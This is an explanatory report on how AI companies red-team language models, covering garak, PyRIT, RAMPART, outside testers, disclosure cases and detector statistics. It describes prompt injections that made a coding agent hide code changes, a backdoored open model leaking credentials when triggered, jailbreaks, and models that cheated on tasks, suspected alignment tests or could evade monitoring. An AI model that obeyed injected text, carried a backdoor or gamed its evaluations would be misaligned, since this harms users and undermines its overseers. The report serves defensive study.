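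By default, garak collects five replies to each prompt. A result of 840/840 means all 840 replies seemed acceptable. If any did not, garak marks the test as failed and gives the failure rate. It also writes a report of every attempt and a separate "hit log" of the attacks that worked, so a tester can read the replies.

One family of probes uses the dead-grandmother trick. Another tests whether code written by the model calls for software packages that don't exist, which is dangerous because an attacker could publish a malicious package under the invented name. Other probes cover leaked training data, images and audio, and agents, the last in a module called agent_breaker. NVIDIA labels probes by technique, using the *Summon a Demon* catalogue among other schemes, so a tester can run every probe that shares a label.

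A model can get a good score on a security test because it isn't capable enough to follow the attack. This likely happened in NVIDIA's own sample results, where ChatGPT did much worse on the encoding probes than text-babbage-001, an older and weaker model. The older model failed on only two kinds of encoding, probably because it couldn't decode the others.

### A scanner and a construction kit

The two tools have similar parts under different names:

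| Job | garak | PyRIT |
|---|---|---|
| Connect to the system under test | Generator | Target |
| Supply the attack | Probe | Dataset and attack strategy |
| Alter the prompt | Buff | Converter |
| Judge the reply | Detector | Scorer |
| Keep the record | Report and hit log | Memory |

PyRIT and garak differ in how much the tester must decide. Someone can give garak the name of a model and have it run every active probe with the recommended detectors, which makes it convenient for comparing two models or two versions of the same model. But no library contains a probe for a particular shop's discount code. With PyRIT, the tester can make obtaining that code the goal, choose a strategy and write a scorer that looks for the code. However, two testers may build different tests, and then their results can't be compared.

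This contrast has weakened as both tools have grown. Garak is no longer only a fixed list. Both tools now include Tree of Attacks, in which an attacker model writes several versions of a prompt, drops the weak ones and develops the rest. In turn, Microsoft's *PyRIT* page for version 1.2.1, from December 2026, lists a command-line scanner for repeatable tests and a graphical interface for attacking by hand.

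*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) classes both as tools that an operator has to configure. It proposes an agent, built by the security company Dreadnode, that takes a goal in plain English and assembles and runs the attacks. The paper presents a competing product, but independent evaluators have also found that setting up PyRIT takes expertise.

### How far to trust a failure rate

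Both tools can produce an attack success rate, the share of attempts that give the unwanted result. This rate depends on what counts as an attempt. If a prompt gets a forbidden answer in one of five tries, the rate is 20 percent when each reply counts, but 100 percent when the tester asks only whether the prompt ever worked. GPT‑Red's 84 percent counts scenarios, so it shouldn't be compared with a rate per reply.

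The other problem is that the detector makes mistakes in both directions. In an invented example, a model gives 200 replies, of which 20 are bad. The detector catches 16 of the 20 and wrongly flags 9 of the 180 good ones, so it reports a failure rate of 12.5 percent (25 of 200) when the true rate is 10 percent. The two rates are close because the two kinds of mistake partly cancel out, even though the detector misses 4 bad replies and 36 percent of its alarms are false.

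The general formula is:

reported rate = (share of bad replies caught × true rate) + (share of good replies wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

In the example, that is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.125, or 12.5 percent. A detector that works tolerably well on a model that fails often can become nearly useless as failures get rarer. Suppose the developers fix most of the problem and the true rate falls from 10 percent to 1 percent. The same detector would report about 5.8 percent, so the tenfold improvement would look like a reduction of about half. Roughly 86 percent of its alarms would be false.

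Checking the flagged replies by hand removes false alarms but doesn't find the replies the detector missed. To estimate how many it missed, someone must also read a random sample of the replies that passed.

garak's documentation has a neat demonstration of the problem. It includes a dummy system that always returns an empty reply, which developers use for testing the software. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, in a version from December 2024, warns that the dummy fails any test that expects the model to argue with a false claim. Silence counts as agreement.

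Microsoft sensibly includes a field in PyRIT's reports for the scorer's measured accuracy. In the sample Base64 run, however, the field contains a note that nobody has yet done an official evaluation of that configuration. The missing evaluation matters less in this run than it would elsewhere, because the scorer only has to recognise a known piece of text, which is much easier than judging whether a reply gives useful help to a criminal. Rubinlake advises companies not to let PyRIT's scores block a software release automatically, since they vary between runs and include false positives.

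### When the target is an agent

A scorer that reads only an agent's reply can misjudge what the agent did. It will pass an agent that refuses to send a file it has already sent, and fail one that claims to have switched off a firewall it cannot reach.

*Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (June 2026) describes tests of PyRIT against GPT-4 and Azure OpenAI services. It was published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that worked with the OWASP AI Exchange, a security project. The paper found PyRIT strong at sending prompts in bulk, carrying on hostile conversations and keeping records. Its main criticism is that PyRIT could not observe an agent's tool calls or track its internal state, and had no built-in way to test several agents working together. It also found PyRIT hard for beginners to learn.

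The evaluation gives figures such as more than 95 percent coverage for core red teaming and 40 percent for checking agents at the level of the whole system. It shows no calculation behind them, so they are best read as "good" and "poor". Its tests of "memory poisoning" consist only of falsely telling the model that it received some permission in the past and checking whether it believes this. They don't cover the different problem of an attacker who can write a false entry into an agent's stored memory.

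The Cloud Security Alliance published a plan for measuring such attacks, with 20 prompts for each type and a target success rate below 5 percent. The figures printed with the plan are sample output, not findings. One success in 20 is exactly 5 percent, so a model would meet the target only by resisting all 20 prompts. Even that would prove little, because if each prompt had a 10 percent chance of working, the model would still resist all 20 about 12 percent of the time.

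Microsoft had already released RAMPART, which addresses part of the criticism. *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (May 2026) describes it as a test framework, built on PyRIT, for engineers developing an agent. Its tests check which tools the agent used and what effects followed, as well as the text. Its most mature tests cover prompt injection through documents, emails and other material the agent reads. When red teamers find a flaw, engineers can turn it into a test that runs after every change to the product.

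RAMPART can repeat a test and require, for example, that the agent behave safely in at least 80 percent of runs. This is more realistic than a single try, but a test with few runs is unreliable. An agent that leaks data 30 percent of the time would still pass a ten-run test about 38 percent of the time by luck, compared with about 2 percent for a 100-run test. An 80 percent threshold may also be too low for a serious flaw. An agent that leaks data in one run out of ten comfortably meets it, yet an attacker who sends that agent ten poisoned emails has about a 65 percent chance of success.

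Clarity, the other tool in the release, addresses the complaint by Majumdar and colleagues that red teams arrive too late. Before anyone writes code, the product team answers questions about what it plans to build and why, and several AI models separately look for ways the design could fail. Product teams do this early review themselves, rather than the red team. Microsoft's reason for building Clarity supports the complaint. The company finds that its most expensive safety failures usually go back to design decisions that nobody questioned, such as giving an agent a tool it didn't need.

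### What OpenAI and Google share

OpenAI and Google have contributed more through published methods than through software. Google doesn't seem to have released a counterpart to PyRIT or garak. OpenAI (2026) announced in March 2026 that it was acquiring Promptfoo, whose open-source tool lets developers list test cases in a configuration file and run attacks against their applications. People at more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies already used Promptfoo's tools. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for business agents, and promised to continue the open-source project. Because OpenAI didn't develop Promptfoo's tool, it reveals little about how OpenAI attacks its own models.

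Automated attackers tend to find one trick that works and repeat it. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI split the job in two to avoid this. A language model first wrote a varied list of attack goals, with a way to check whether each had been achieved. They then used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model by trial and error, rewarding it for achieving a goal and for doing so differently from its previous attempts. The resulting attacks were more varied than those from earlier methods and still effective, both for prompt injection and for drawing out unsafe answers.

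Google DeepMind focused on attackers who adapt. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Shi and colleagues tested whether prompt injections hidden in material such as emails could make Gemini leak a user's private information. Their automated attacks revised the hidden text based on Gemini's responses, and Google ran them continually against successive versions of the model. Some defences that worked against fixed attacks did much worse against attacks that adapted to them. Training Gemini on successful attacks made it more resistant, though not immune.

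That result also matters for the free tools, because garak's fixed probes aren't reworded after each failure, as a real attacker's prompts can be. The adaptive attacks in garak and PyRIT come closer to a real attack if the user has a capable attacker model and can afford repeated attempts.

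## Outside experts, published findings and staff moves

Anyone can download garak or PyRIT and use it to attack a chatbot, but outsiders need an invitation from the developer to test an unreleased model. OpenAI has published the most detailed terms for these invitations.

### OpenAI's testers

When OpenAI took applications for its network in 2023, it wanted people with proven expertise in a relevant field, a passion for AI safety and no conflicts of interest. It also looked for people from varied backgrounds and countries, and for fluency in more than one language. Experience with AI was optional. OpenAI would pay members for time spent on a project, at a rate it didn't announce. Members worked under non-disclosure agreements and might have to keep a project confidential indefinitely, but they could still publish their other research.

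It is hard to tell whether OpenAI still uses the network. In December 2024, OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* named it as part of the company's external red teaming. VentureBeat reported that members of the network attacked ChatGPT agent in 2025. In November of that year, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* mentioned "structured red teaming efforts" with outside experts but not the network. Astra's system card credits particular tests to the UK's AI Security Institute and to Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attacks on AI. The card's safety overview also refers to external jailbreak testing without identifying the testers, some of whom may belong to the network.

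OpenAI's changing use of the term "red teaming" adds to the confusion. In 2023 it acknowledged that people used the term for a broad range of ways to assess risk, including exploring what a model can do. By late 2025 it kept the term for attacks on particular safeguards and called some of the exploration "subject-matter expert probing". In one such exercise, specialists tried their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that answers any request, then scored how much its advice would help a novice. Someone who did this work as a red teamer in 2023 might have a different title now.

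OpenAI has expanded its work with specialist organisations. In *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, it listed METR, Apollo Research and the US and UK government institutes among its outside testers. Such organisations usually run their own tests, but sometimes they review OpenAI's. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI deliberately trained a copy to be dangerous, to find out how dangerous a criminal could make the model. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to critique its method. It changed the training in response to some suggestions and explained why it rejected others.

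People without a contract can report flaws through OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty. The program accepts reports of prompt injections that hijack a user's agent if the attack works at least half the time. An attacker could still succeed with a less reliable attack by repeating it.

### Pay, secrecy and independence

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors money or free use of its models, though some decline. It says payment never depends on the result. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but the hope of another contract could still influence an assessor.

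Control over publication seems to me<br>

a tighter constraint than pay. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their reports for confidentiality and accuracy. It has printed extracts from its contracts. One allows non-commercial research publications only with OpenAI's written approval, and treats the output of unreleased models as confidential. Another exempts results from publicly released versions and lifts most secrecy after two years. OpenAI can therefore block a report on an unreleased model, which is when a warning would be most useful.

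It has allowed some awkward findings through. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recounts several:

- The UK institute found a single jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked across the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had supplied.
- METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR stopped counting successes in which the model had cheated.
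- Apollo found no sign that GPT-5.5 deliberately did badly on a test, but in 52 percent of samples the model's reasoning showed that it suspected a test of its alignment.

These cases show that OpenAI tolerates criticism, but nobody outside the company knows which reports, if any, it refused to approve.

Time is another limit. The UK institute concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but it couldn't complete its tests of Astra as an agent, so it made no claim about whether Astra would succeed. Outside testing also carries risks. OpenAI disclosed that Irregular, one of its cybersecurity testing partners, misconfigured a supposedly isolated test and gave the models access to the public internet.

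### Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance

Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance, or EXTRA, in late July 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats*. Through the alliance, Microsoft's AI Red Team has given unrestricted gifts to 18 university labs on six continents and is building a pool of specialists who will join its tests.

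Two of the labs, NYU's Alignment Research Group (NYU, 2026) and Emily Tseng's lab at the University of Washington (Pistorius, 2026), have disclosed receiving $25,000 each. If all 18 gifts were that size, Microsoft spent $450,000.

Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* argues that finding many of the most dangerous failures takes specialist, linguistic or regional knowledge that no internal team can fully supply. The argument is convincing for languages, since the team's members speak 17 of the world's several thousand. Microsoft also points to ordinary cybersecurity, where independent researchers routinely find flaws that the maker missed. Its case would have been stronger with an example of an AI failure that its own team missed and an outsider caught, but it doesn't give one.

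The gifts leave researchers free to choose their questions, but Microsoft chooses the recipients, and some of them know the company well. Emily Tseng, who leads the Washington lab, previously held a postdoctoral fellowship at Microsoft Research and contributed to its AI safety work. Such ties are unsurprising in a small field, but they make her less of an outsider than the word "external" suggests.

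Microsoft doesn't promise that the labs receiving money will see unreleased models, while the specialists will take part in actual tests. Their independence will depend on terms that Microsoft left out of the announcement, including pay, confidentiality and the right to publish.

### NVIDIA and Google

NVIDIA mainly documents how people who have already found a flaw can report it, either through a form or by writing to its product security team. On 10 September 2025, the security company Cato Networks reported through NVIDIA's bug bounty that loading a malicious model in NeMo, NVIDIA's software for building AI models, could give an attacker initial access to a company's systems (Cato Networks, 2026). NVIDIA's side reproduced the flaw within two days. NVIDIA accepted the report in February 2026, and the flaw received a CVE on 17 February.

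Google's staff write little about outside testers in their accounts of the AI Red Team. The team draws on threat intelligence and published research, which bring in outsiders' knowledge without including outsiders in its exercises.

### What the teams publish

NVIDIA's *AI Red Team* page lists 16 posts from between December 2024 and July 2026. Half the titles mention agents, and most of the posts explain a specific attack or defence. Some concern other companies' products, such as an October 2025 post that discusses coding tools including Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. Developers can act on these posts immediately, but the posts don't provide a record of how NVIDIA's own products performed.

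Microsoft writes more about how to run a red team, and supports its lessons with case studies. In one case reported by SC Media, its red team combined a language model with persuasion tactics and speech-to-text and text-to-speech software to see whether the system could automate a scam. Such a case would be hard to cover with standard safety tests, because the danger comes from the combination. Google's invented examples are useful to newcomers but don't show what its testers found.

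OpenAI reports results for each model, which makes it the easiest of the four companies to hold accountable to specific figures. Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 selected prompt injections and estimated an 8.5 percent chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, compared with 27.0 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also corrects its system cards after publication. Six days after releasing Astra, it added a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't prove the model is reliable outside them.

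### Should a model have a CVE?

In *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* (September 2025), NVIDIA's team also proposed two questions to ask before giving an AI model a CVE, an entry in the public register of software flaws. Has the model failed at its intended job in a way that breaks a security guarantee? Is the problem specific to this model, so that an entry would help people fix it? NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no.

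NVIDIA compares a model to a database. In a blind SQL injection attack, someone sends a website carefully built queries and extracts private data one bit at a time. The database answers correctly, and the fault lies with the website for passing those queries on. Likewise, NVIDIA argues, a jailbroken model is processing its input as trained, and the application around it should have controlled access or caught the attack. NVIDIA makes an exception for a model that somebody has deliberately backdoored by poisoning its training data, because that backdoor sits in a particular file and an entry could warn people away from it.

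The argument is convenient for NVIDIA because it publishes models, but the NeMo case suggests that the company also accepts the other half of the rule. In that case, the danger came from a malicious model, and the CVE was assigned to NVIDIA's software.

The database comparison is weaker for prompt injection. A website can stop SQL injection by keeping commands separate from data, which a language model can't reliably do. A customer could also remove much of the risk by changing models. In OpenAI's own tests, resistance to indirect prompt injection rose from 96.23 percent to 99.79 percent with Astra. Still, a CVE works best when a fix closes the entry, and no model yet resists every injection. NVIDIA is probably right about the CVE register, but it puts too much of the blame on the application.

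### The Codex disclosure

NVIDIA's team found that malicious third-party code in a software project could make Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, alter a developer's program and conceal the change. The team reported this privately to OpenAI on 1 July 2025 under coordinated disclosure, the practice of giving a product's maker time to respond before publication.

On 24 July, OpenAI asked how much the attack added to the ordinary danger of malicious third-party code, and whether a person reviewing the changes would notice it. NVIDIA replied four days later that an AI-assisted attack can adapt and that manual review has limits. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack didn't significantly raise the risk, and planned no changes.

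OpenAI considered what the attack adds for someone who can already run code inside the project, which is not much. NVIDIA was more concerned that the attacker could now turn the developer's own assistant against them. In *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, published in April 2026, NVIDIA called OpenAI's assessment fair but still described the weakness as a vulnerability. It advised developers to lock outside code to exact versions, limit which files an agent may change and have separate security agents check its work. NVIDIA didn't say in its timeline who made the decision at OpenAI, so the decision may not reflect the view of OpenAI's red teamers.

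### The joint white paper

Microsoft and NVIDIA have worked together more directly on open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) introduced a joint white paper on 16 October. Scovetta manages security assurance at Microsoft, so the paper is evidence of cooperation between the companies but not necessarily between their red teams.

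The paper sorts the risks into 30 types under five headings: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human and AI interaction, and bias. Markovic (2026) writes in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* that the paper's main practical advice is to check where a model came from before testing how it behaves. Someone may have altered the file on its way to the customer, and fine-tuning or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without reducing its performance. The two companies recommend cryptographic signatures, which prove that a file matches the one its publisher released. A customer who gets an unsigned model should record its integrity as an open risk.

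This advice implies a limit on red teaming. Markovic describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a small open model. When the model ran inside OpenAI's Codex tool and the trigger appeared, it disclosed the project's credentials. A tester who never found the trigger would have seen nothing wrong. A signature wouldn't help either if the publisher had planted the backdoor, so customers still have to decide whom to trust.

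NVIDIA and Microsoft are also founding partners of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which shares open security tools. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* does not list Google or OpenAI as partners.

### Staff moves

The best-documented move between the teams is Will Pearce's. According to his NVIDIA biography, *Will Pearce*, he led the red team for Trustworthy ML at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, before joining NVIDIA's AI Red Team. A conference biography from Swiss Cyber Storm (2022) lists him at NVIDIA at least six months before the company publicly introduced the team. He could therefore have brought experience from Microsoft to the framework that NVIDIA published in 2023, although neither biography describes his part in it.

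Staff also meet without changing employers. Pearce helped design and host a hacking contest for the AI Village, a group at the DEF CON security conference, according to SANS's *Will Pearce*. His NVIDIA colleague Lucas had the same role at the 2022 event, according to NVIDIA's *Joseph Lucas*. Moves involving Google's or OpenAI's red teams are much harder to document.

One staff move can't explain much of what the teams have in common. NVIDIA and Microsoft both combine security specialists with machine-learning experts, but any company attacking an AI system would need both. They also plan their tests differently. The clearest borrowing is in Microsoft's PyRIT, which adopted tests from NVIDIA's garak, but Microsoft's engineers needed only garak's public code to do that.
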